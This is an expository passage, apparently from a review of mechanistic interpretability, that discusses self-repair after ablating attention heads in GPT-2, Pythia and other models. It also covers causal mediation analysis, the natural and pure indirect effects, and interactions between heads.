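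This means that ablating the name movers also removes some of the opposition to "Mary". To measure how much this contributes to self-repair, the researchers compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. Head $c$'s share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)},$$

where the sum covers everything downstream of the ablated heads. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. (L10H7 can respond only to the name movers in layer 9, because the third is in its own layer.)

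The 39% is a share of the compensation, not of the name movers' contribution to the logits. Suppose the name movers add 3.0 to the logit difference and later heads restore 2.5 after the ablation. About 1.0 of the 2.5 would come from the negative heads subtracting less, and the other 1.5 from heads that contribute more. The total effect of ablating the name movers would be 0.5. In the intact model, though, the name movers add 2.0 once the suppression they trigger in the negative heads is subtracted. DLA gives 3.0 because it leaves out this suppression, while ablation gives 0.5 because it also counts extra output from backup heads that is absent in the intact run.

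Backup heads and negative heads respond in opposite ways to the loss of the name movers. When the name movers that predict "Mary" are removed, the negative heads attend to that name less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it. Both changes raise the logit difference, so McDougall and colleagues count both as self-repair. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, the negative heads' part corresponds to erasure that stops when there is less to erase.

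McDougall and colleagues do not know exactly which signal the backup heads respond to. They removed the part of the name movers' output that lay along the correct name's unembedding direction and sent only the remainder to the later heads' queries. Most backup heads responded almost as before, so some other part of the name movers' output must influence them. The unembedding direction did matter for the negative heads, but it was only part of the signal.

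One of the two negative heads also compensates for the other. When L10H7 lowers a token's logit, L11H10 has less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 alone makes L11H10 suppress the token more, so the ablation can understate how much L10H7 subtracts in the intact model.

### What a negative direct effect says about a role

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls heads 10.7 and 11.10 "detrimental" because logit attribution shows that they lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. The label fits their direct effect on those prompts but describes their role poorly. Copy suppression hurts in the name task because the correct answer is always a word that has already appeared. The same behaviour helps after "All's fair in love and", where the copied word is wrong.

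On average, L10H7 reduces the model's loss on ordinary text, but it worsens almost as many completions as it improves. McDougall and colleagues saw a similar balance in nearly all the heads in layers 9 to 11. A negative score on a particular set of prompts is therefore not unusual, even for a head that is useful overall.

On repeated sequences of random tokens, L10H7 lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would copy, and it had the highest score for this behaviour of any head in GPT-2 small. "Negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" accurately describe what it does on the two tasks, but copy suppression explains both behaviours without assuming that the head has a special rule for names or random sequences.

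Researchers can make the opposite mistake with heads that appear helpful. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) studies heads that promote a model's learned facts over contradictory information in the prompt. It finds that strengthening these heads can also inhibit correct facts, and concludes that they suppress copying in general rather than specifically detecting false statements.

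The hedging explanation is harder to reject because it concerns why suppression might be useful. A language model's loss is a negative log probability, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. If a model choosing between two tokens lowers the probability of the more likely one from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss rises by about 0.10 when that token is right and falls by about 2.30 when it is wrong. The change therefore reduces the average loss if the more likely token is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

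McDougall and colleagues found some support for this idea. L10H7's direct effect stood out among the heads of GPT-2 small for spreading probability over more tokens and for reducing a measure of overconfidence. (Their text also states that removing this effect leaves the model underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with that result.)

Hedging and copy suppression are compatible explanations of L10H7, but they differ on when the head should act. A head that hedged in general would weaken any confident prediction. L10H7 mainly weakens predictions of tokens that have already appeared, so hedging is at most a benefit of copy suppression.

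McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads might form because they limit overconfidence, correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or stop the model from repeating the current token. GPT-2 could tend to repeat the current token because it uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding. This cannot be the whole explanation for copy suppression, since Pythia models have separate matrices and still show weaker forms of it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that copying develops in training before suppression matures. This order is consistent with suppression correcting earlier copying, but also with it limiting overconfidence, because a model must make confident predictions before a head can usefully weaken them.

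## Removing single heads on ordinary text

The compensation in Chinchilla 7B and GPT-2 appeared mostly on factual statements and sentences containing names, which researchers had chosen to study one behaviour. Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text when only one head is removed. They found it in every model family they tried, especially in the later layers. It usually restored only part of the head's contribution, and the amount varied greatly from token to token.

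### Measuring the repair of one head

They ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens of the Pile, the collection of text that its developers had used to train it. For each head and token, they recorded the head's direct effect on the logit of the token that actually came next. Then they resample-ablated the head and recorded how much that logit changed, measuring every logit relative to the mean over the vocabulary. In symbols, their measure of compensation is

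$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the head's direct effect and both changes are the ablated value minus the intact one. For their example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal costs only 0.2, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head contributed, if the replacement's own direct effect is about zero.

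If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call a negative result "downstream breakage" because later components do worse without the head, and they do not examine it further.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects cases where the head matters little. Rushing and Nanda therefore compared heads by averaging over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on these tokens. These results may not hold for the other 98% of tokens.

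### Why the amount varies so much

McGrath and colleagues found only a loose relation between a layer's direct effect and the effect of ablating it in most layers of Chinchilla. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing whole layers was too drastic and that removing single heads would give cleaner results, but the results were no cleaner.

In Pythia-410M, L22H11 looks self-repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from far less than the head's direct effect to far more. When repair exceeds a positive direct effect, ablating the head makes the right token more likely. Other heads showed no clear relation between the two scores. This is unsurprising for a head that rarely writes much to the output, but L20H14 often does. Later components may restore almost everything it contributes. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism or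 follow simple rules.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes this and attributes the apparent disorder partly to the ablations. The replacement output, taken from a random text, may closely resemble the original, differ from it slightly or point the opposite way, so each ablation removes a different amount of signal. Later components could respond in exact proportion to the signal removed and still seem erratic. The self-repair formula accounts for differences in the replacement's direct effect, but Rushing and Nanda often plot the original direct effect instead, which adds scatter.

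*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that, on the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads its intervention could reach responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal. In its four larger models, the strength of a component's response correlated with how well its input weights matched the vector written by the neurons under test (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). These results make a simple rule more plausible than it seemed in 2024, but they come from two narrow tasks, and nobody has shown that the same rule accounts for the variation on ordinary text.

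### Repair by the final normalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. The last MLP in this model runs in parallel with the attention heads, so removing one of those heads cannot affect the MLP's output. The only thing that can change downstream of the head is the normalisation scale.

Let $L$ be the correct token's logit in the intact run, $d$ the head's direct effect, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the scales before and after the ablation. Assume that the replacement contributes nothing to the logit and that no other component changes. The unscaled sum behind the logit then falls from $\sigma L$ to $\sigma(L-d)$, and the model divides it by $\tilde\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. The logit therefore changes by

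$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}-1\right)L \;-\; \frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}\,d .$$

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, also rescaled. Subtracting the expected change of $-d$ leaves a self-repair of

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}-1\right)(L-d).$$

This is positive if the scale shrinks and the rest of the model still favours the correct token.

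The scale usually does shrink, because it is proportional to the length of the final residual stream (after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean). Write the stream as $u+h$, where $h$ is the head's output and $u$ is everything else. Its squared length is

$$\lVert u\rVert^2 + 2\,u\cdot h + \lVert h\rVert^2 .$$

Zero ablation leaves the stream with a squared length of $\lVert u\rVert^2$, so the stream gets shorter unless the head's output points strongly against the rest. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the output of a head with a high direct effect tends to point the same way as the rest, since other components are probably predicting the same token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another vector, which adds some length back.

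Their measurements fit this account. Among the 2% of tokens where L11H2 in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the scale shrank on 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

A small change in scale can matter because it multiplies the whole remaining logit. If $L$ is 12, $d$ is 0.5 and $\sigma/\tilde\sigma$ is 1.02, normalisation restores 0.02 × 11.5 = 0.23, nearly half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda say that removing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by about 5%. That would restore about 0.61, so the logit would rise by about 0.1 even though a helpful head was removed. They observed such rises when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Zero ablation is not always so extreme, and for one head in GPT-2 small all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts.

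This kind of repair multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from fixed biases. It can make the model more confident, but it does not replace any lost information and cannot move the right token ahead of a wrong one. Whether it counts as repair depends on the definition of the direct effect. Path patching to the logits recomputes the final normalisation, so the direct effect it measures already includes the rescaling.

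### How much does normalisation restore?

Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. In many layers, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

The 30% figure is rough. Dividing by a head's direct effect on each token gives some huge values, so Rushing and Nanda counted results below 0% as 0% and those above 100% as 100%. Two tokens with values of −100% and 100% would average zero before this adjustment and 50% after it. They acknowledge that the 30% may partly mean that normalisation restores more than the entire direct effect on 30% of tokens. Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1.0 and 0.6 is restored, 30% of the direct effect is 0.3, which is half of the repair.

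Later experiments have found a smaller role for normalisation, though in different settings. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed groups of heads that attend to the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. With ten such heads removed, GPT-2 XL restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Copy suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this by subtracting less, and other heads and MLPs for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. One likely reason is that both names have high logits, so the difference between them is smaller than either logit measured against the vocabulary mean, and rescaling has less to amplify.

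*Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation scales fixed while removing the name movers from GPT-2 small. The known backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, while the average growth for other heads fell below zero. Rescaling therefore made many unrelated heads look slightly like backups, but it does not explain most of the growth in the known backup heads.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined. The experiment moved neurons towards their values for the opposite verdict instead of deleting their output, so the residual stream was less likely to shrink. The paper still recommends holding the normalisation scale fixed in deletion experiments.

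Gradient-based scores have the same problem, according to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). An ordinary gradient includes the compensating change in scale, so it underestimates a component's importance. The proposed correction treats $\sigma$ as a constant when computing the gradient, as DLA does.

### A few neurons that erase less

McGrath and colleagues traced much of the compensation in Chinchilla to late MLPs that lower the answer's logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda examined individual neurons in such layers. An MLP's output is the sum of vectors from thousands of neurons, so one can compute each neuron's direct effect.

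They ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M and selected the tokens where the last MLP repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose direct effect rose most. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less once the head was gone. The MLP as a whole usually raised the correct logit in the intact run, so its total effect would not have shown that this neuron lowered it. But choosing the neuron with the largest rise tends to select neurons that started low, so their negative starting values are somewhat weaker evidence for erasure.

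Single neurons can have large effects. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, one of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer restored at least 10% of the direct effect of L30H8. A few neurons also restored a considerable share in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely change, while many of the other 40% change slightly in ways that largely cancel out. The contributions of the top few can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. The neurons that respond most also vary between tokens. For L10H11, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the selected tokens. The neurons seem to counteract particular kinds of prediction, and which of them matter depends on the text.

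### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They removed heads that favoured the correct name until each model had lost a similar amount of direct contribution, then measured how far the logit difference fell on 2,000 new prompts.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
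|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the model favoured the correct name slightly *more* without the heads. This happened in the three smallest models, while the two largest restored only about a third of the loss. The experiment confirms that self-repair extends to models of 12 billion parameters, but suggests that ablation understates a head's contribution by less in larger models.

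This is partly because the smaller models had more suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. Backup heads still mattered at 12B. When Gupta and colleagues held the main ones at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by about 0.30 more, even though the net change in the contributions of the remaining attention heads had been only 0.07. They suspect that the responses of many heads partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

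The trend with size does not depend entirely on deleting heads. When the heads' weights were rounded to 4 bits instead, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model, though not steadily in between. All these results come from name prompts, so they don't establish that larger models repair less on ordinary text.

### Can ablation still find the important heads?

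If later components make up for part of what each ablated head contributed, a researcher who searches for important heads by ablation might miss some. Rushing and Nanda reply that such a search usually needs to separate important heads from unimportant ones, not measure each effect precisely. A few heads contribute far more than the rest, so even if later components restored 70% of what one of them contributes, as they did for the middle attention layers of Chinchilla 7B, its ablation score would still stand out.

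This argument depends on repair being partial, as it was on average over ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be complete or excessive on narrower sets of prompts, and this was later found in the three smallest Pythia models. In those models, heads that write strongly for the right name would look useless or slightly harmful by their ablation scores. The argument is therefore weakest for circuit studies, where researchers would most like to rely on it, because those studies nearly always use narrow prompts.

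Uneven repair also affects heads near the cutoff, and Rushing and Nanda concede that some may fall on the wrong side of it. They study only the repair of direct effects. A head that matters because it influences another head has little direct effect to restore, so the results provide little evidence about how the model responds to its removal.

They recommend avoiding zero ablation, fixing the normalisation scale, or using path patching. Fixing the scale removes one side effect of the ablation, but the result is no longer the head's total effect, because the model would normally recompute the scale.

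### The iterative inference hypothesis

The arithmetic of normalisation restores part of a removed head's contribution. To explain why later heads sometimes take over a task, Rushing and Nanda use the *iterative inference hypothesis*, which researchers had proposed for networks with residual connections by 2017. It holds that the residual stream carries a current estimate of the output, and that many layers act to reduce the error in that estimate instead of each preparing a specialised input for later layers.

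On this view, an early component might write a signal that the next word should be a name. The first head able to supply the name does so, and its output also signals that the name has been supplied. If that head is missing, the original signal is still in the stream, so a later head responds to it. This explanation doesn't require spare heads that developed to cope with damage.

Rushing and Nanda tested one consequence of the hypothesis by adding a head's output to the stream that the same head reads. Some heads, such as L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, then wrote less for the correct token. L21H1's reduction grew as they added its output at one, three and five times its normal strength. One would expect this if the head's output indicates that its task is already done. But other heads wrote more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict.

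The backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary text with no ablation, so "backup" describes their place in one task better than their general function. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But that swap is itself a drastic ablation, because it amounts to deleting everything between the two groups of heads.

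Other heads fit the hypothesis poorly. Rushing and Nanda report that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, though they did not test this systematically. S-Inhibition heads also belong to a chain of specialised steps, where each head depends on a particular input from an earlier one. The hypothesis may therefore hold for tasks that several heads can perform independently, but not for those that require a fixed sequence.

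Later support for the hypothesis is mostly indirect. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) found that the loss of predictions read from the residual stream decreases through the layers. That would also happen if every layer added its own fixed part of the answer regardless of the current prediction. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as further support, but self-repair isn't an independent test because the hypothesis was meant to explain it.

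Patrawala and colleagues measured corrections between neighbouring layers in unablated models, which are more direct evidence that layers react to what earlier ones have just written. They interpret these corrections as one layer proposing features and the next rejecting the unsuitable ones. In OLMo 7B the pattern was absent after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%, so it depends on training, not only on the architecture. They did not test whether each correction brings the prediction closer to the right token. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but has backup heads, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain all self-repair.

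## Heads as mediators of a changed input

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads by replacing their outputs with outputs from unrelated texts. Causal mediation analysis instead treats a head as a mediator of the effect that a deliberate change to the prompt has on the output, so the head's score depends on a pair of prompts. One can remove the head's contribution from the run on the original prompt or insert it into the run on the changed prompt, and the two experiments can give very different results. In GPT-2 small, one name mover ranks twelfth of 144 heads by removal and first by insertion.

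### Natural direct and indirect effects

The framework comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, considered how to separate an exposure's direct effect on a disease from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. They showed that the most common method, adjusting for the intermediate, can give a biased estimate. Randomising the exposure doesn't solve the problem without further assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each person spends time both exposed and unexposed.

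Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, trace the "pure direct effect" to an earlier paper. Their example is smoking, which may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. The pure direct effect is the effect smoking would have if it didn't change blood pressure. To measure it, researchers would have to make people smoke while holding each person's blood pressure at the level it would have had without smoking. They can't observe that level in someone they have already made smoke.

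*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) calls this the natural direct effect and gives a matching definition of the indirect effect. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. An experimenter can isolate the drug's direct effect by holding aspirin fixed. But holding variables fixed cannot remove the direct effect while keeping the effect through aspirin. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug.

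In a linear model the two natural effects add up to the total effect, but in other models they may not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing alone. If aspirin also does nothing alone, Pearl's indirect effect is zero too, even though giving the patient the drug cures them.

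Another definition of the indirect effect is what a treated patient loses when we take away the aspirin that the treatment led them to take. In this example, they lose the whole cure. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses this definition and notes that Pearl's version and the natural direct effect do not sum to the total effect. Noising, which replaces a head's output in the run on the original prompt, estimates the NIE in this second sense.

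As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, one can run a neural network on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Researchers can therefore compute every quantity in Pearl's definitions, but they still have to choose which one to compute.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" to study attention heads. The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They measured bias as the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring". They then changed "she" to "he". If the model associates nurses with women, "he" should point to the farmer and raise the ratio.

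The total effect is the proportional rise in the ratio, so a value of 1 means the ratio doubled. On Winobias, a set of such sentences, the total effect averaged 0.249 in GPT-2 small and 1.049 in GPT-2 XL. These averages exclude sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. Without these exclusions, the average for GPT-2 small is 0.115.

The mediator was each head's attention weights, not its output. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers ran the "she" prompt but gave a head the last word's attention weights from the "he" prompt. To measure the direct effect, they changed the pronoun to "he" but kept the attention weights from the "she" prompt. Everything before the pronoun is identical in the two prompts, so the heads move the same information from those positions. The information they move from the pronoun does change, and this design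 counts that change as part of the direct effect.

When all heads were changed together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest, a distilled version with six layers. In GPT-2 small, a greedy search found ten heads that together matched the indirect effect of all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, offsetting heads that increased it.

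In one example, head 5.10 attended to the stereotypical candidate, 5.8 to the words after it, and 4.6 to the other candidate. These patterns suggest that the heads help determine whom the pronoun refers to. The indirect effect only identified which heads to examine, and this part of their role was inferred from their attention.

Vig and colleagues were surprised that the heads' separate effects summed to nearly their joint effect, with a difference of 0.7% to 11.3%, and that the direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total effect. They showed that the second result requires a no-interaction condition, meaning that changing a head's attention must have the same effect whichever pronoun the prompt contains.

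Unlike the effects of heads, the effects of neurons were far from additive. On prompts such as "The nurse said that", where the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the separate effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Part of this gap may come from how effects are measured. They are proportional changes in a ratio, so independent influences multiply. Two changes that each double the ratio have effects of 1.0 alone and 3.0 together. If each raises the ratio by 10%, they have effects of 0.10 alone and 0.21 together, almost the sum. The head effects in GPT-2 small were closer to the second case, so their near-additivity is weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

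### Does a bias score identify a bias head?

Later methods score heads for social bias, select the top ones and ablate them. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits one of these methods on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method prompts a model to say which of two social groups is, for example, more trustworthy. It labels an answer unfair if the model picks a group and fair if the model declines or hedges. A head's score measures how strongly the head writes along a reference direction while the model produces the answer, so the score is closer to DLA than to a mediation effect. The method selects heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

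In Qwen, a map of heads built from answer length alone, without the fairness labels, had a correlation of −0.950 with the fairness map, which suggested that the scores measured length. Alam then asked the same questions with prompts that called for long or short answers. Length explained 1% of the variation in the score among the short answers, while the choice of prompt explained 64% over all the answers. The prompts differed in several ways at once, so it is unknown which difference was responsible.

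Among the short answers, the unfair label had a correlation of 0.95 with the presence of a group's name, so it was impossible to isolate fairness. A head that responds to the word "women" would get the same score as a head that promotes a stereotype about women.

Ablation did not support the bias reading either. In every set of results clean enough to use, ablating the selected heads increased unfair answers, either slightly or clearly. One run on Llama seemed to reduce unfairness by 0.127, but 31% of its answers were too garbled or evasive to classify. When Alam ablated heads that scored highly on fair answers only, the models often chose an answer where they had previously declined to. The experiment could therefore detect an effect of this size, which makes the failure to reduce unfairness more informative. However, the audit used only 60 questions to find the heads, against 2,516 in the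 original work, and this smaller scale may still have weakened its results.

Vig and colleagues' design avoids the problem with prompts because each pair differs in one word. But Alam argues that such pairs have a version of the other problem, since the label amounts to the presence of that word. Swapping "she" for "he" changes the grammatical gender along with whatever stereotype the model applies. A large indirect effect supports the claim that a head passes on the pronoun's influence over the choice of continuation. The claim that the head contains a bias about nurses needs more evidence, since the head might do the same thing when no stereotype is involved.

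### Two backgrounds, four runs

Vig and colleagues' no-interaction condition is the starting point for *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. With $x$ for the original prompt and $x'$ for the changed one, as before, two prompts and two possible outputs for the head give four runs:

| Run | Prompt | Head's output from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $x$ | $x$ | $Y(x,h(x))$ |
| Noising | $x$ | $x'$ | $Y(x,h(x'))$ |
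| Denoising | $x'$ | $x$ | $Y(x',h(x))$ |
| Changed | $x'$ | $x'$ | $Y(x',h(x'))$ |

Noising takes the head's contribution out of the original run, and the resulting loss is the NIE. Denoising restores the head's original output in the changed run, and the resulting gain is the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\text{NIE} = Y(x,h(x)) - Y(x,h(x')),$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(x',h(x)) - Y(x',h(x')).$$

Both expressions change the head's output in the same way. They differ in the background, meaning everything else that the prompt determines. The interaction (INT) is the difference between them:

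$$\text{INT} = Y(x,h(x)) - Y(x,h(x')) - Y(x',h(x)) + Y(x',h(x')).$$

Adding PIE to INT cancels the last two terms and leaves the NIE, so $\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$. This split comes from *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013). In the example of Pearl's patient, aspirin takes the place of the head, and the outcome is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Only the original run gives 1, so the PIE is 0 and the NIE of 1 is entirely interaction.

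Pearl defines the indirect effect with the treatment off, so the NIE in his work and in that of Vig and colleagues is the PIE in this notation. The labels also depend on which prompt is treated as the original. Swapping $x$ and $x'$ turns the PIE into the NIE with its sign reversed.

PIE and INT depend on the background against which one changes the head, not on how its output reaches the logits, so they do not correspond to the head's direct and indirect effects.

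### Head L9H9

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the decomposition to GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. In each of their 1,000 prompt pairs, the changed prompt was a three-name sentence of the kind Wang and colleagues had used for their knockouts. The outcome in all four runs was the logit difference between the two names in the original sentence.

The name mover L9H9 has the largest PIE of any head. Inserting its original output into the three-name run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing that output from the original run lowers the difference by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281, nearly as large as the PIE and opposite in sign.

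Several heads show how different the two scores can be:

| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
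| L3H0 | duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H6 is the most awkward case for noising. It copies the right name to the output, yet removing it helps the model, and it ranks 142nd of the 144 heads by NIE. These figures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, the PIE varies between sentence pairs by more than the size of its mean.

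L9H9 can write "Mary" in either background, so its PIE is large. But in the original run, other heads also write "Mary", and the two negative name movers oppose the prediction, less strongly when it weakens. In the three-name run, "Mary" isn't in the text, so a head that suppresses copying has no earlier "Mary" to attend to. Both differences should make the NIE smaller than the PIE.

### When the interaction is small

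If the later layers were linear, adding a head's vector to the residual stream would change the outcome by the same amount whatever else the stream contained, and INT would be zero. A nonzero interaction therefore requires curvature. For example, let the stream be a single number $z = r + h$, where $r$ is the background and $h$ is the head's contribution, and let $Y = z^2$ be the outcome. Raising $h$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to $Y$ if $r$ is 0 but adds 7 if $r$ is 3. The interaction is the difference, 6, which equals the change in the head (1) times the change in the background (3) times the second derivative (2).

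Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. Let $\Psi$ be the outcome as a function of the stream to which the head writes, $\delta_h$ the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_r$ the change in everything else in that stream. Then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_h\rVert\;\lVert\delta_r\rVert\;\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert,$$

where the last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ over the region spanned by the four runs. Similar prompts make the first two factors small. Nearly linear later layers make the third one small.

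Measurements support this. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between NIE and PIE over all heads was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differ in one singular or plural word. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the changed sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three random names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with three random names was 0.15.

The bound also offers a partial explanation for the near-additivity that Vig and colleagues found, since changing "she" to "he" alters the prompt very little. But on the gender bias task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, the rank correlation was 0.603, much lower than on the other tasks with similar prompts. The two results are compatible if most heads have effects close to zero, because a small interaction can then reorder many heads without changing the sums much. Vig and colleagues also intervened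 on attention weights and scored a ratio of probabilities, so the experiments aren't identical.

Artificial test models can hide problems caused by interaction. Tracr compiles a written program into transformer weights, which gives researchers a model whose circuit they already know. Of 129 such programs, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component or input pair. A method that finds the right components in these models may still fail on a trained model that has interaction.

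### Which heads each ranking misses

Ranking by NIE puts the backup heads too low. Four of the eight behave like ordinary name movers, and these rank 4th to 12th by PIE but 15th to 128th by NIE. A circuit made of the top 26 heads by NIE, the same size as Wang and colleagues' circuit, would omit one of these four, L9H0, and the name mover L9H6.

Ranking by PIE has the opposite fault. It leaves out eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, and ranks the ninth, L5H5, only 19th. NIE puts all nine in the top 26. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the three-name sentence contains no repeated name for these heads' mechanism to work on. I would also expect a PIE near zero because these heads help direct the name movers' attention towards one name and away from another. The three-name run contains neither of the scored names, so even a perfect signal about where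 to attend could hardly change the difference between "Mary" and "John".

The low PIE therefore reflects the choice of sentence as well as the heads. Lieberum and colleagues also used denoising, on Chinchilla 70B, but found a very large effect for L24 H18, which guides other heads to the right letter. Both of their prompts contain all four letters, so the right one was available for the guided heads to copy.

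Swapping the two names makes NIE and PIE agree but does not solve the problem. All four induction heads then fall out of the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second with three random names. If the swap replaces every mention, the repeated name appears in the same positions in both prompts, so heads that signal where it first appeared would write nearly the same output in both. A researcher who used only such pairs would get consistent rankings but miss part of the circuit.

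### Ablating groups of heads

Scores for single heads leave out a further kind of interaction, between heads that the researcher changes together. For two heads or groups $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{effect of ablating both} = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A,B).$$

The cross-interaction (xINT) between two heads is the change in either head's natural indirect effect (NIE) when the other is ablated. It is positive if each head matters more without the other and negative if each matters less. Larger sets of heads also have an interaction term for every combination of three or more.

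Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowers it by about 4.75. Ablating only the circuit has the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so the cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5.

The figure of 3.68 is the whole effect of changing the sentence. The last word is the same in both sentences, and only heads bring information to it from elsewhere, so replacing every head's output reproduces the three-name run. When only the circuit is ablated, the other 118 heads still receive the original words but not the circuit's normal output. These heads help when the circuit is working, but now they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well *raises* the logit difference by about 1.1.

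Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, as expected of steps in a chain, where losing one step reduces the effect of losing another. The strongest interaction was between L8H6 and L5H5, at −0.503.

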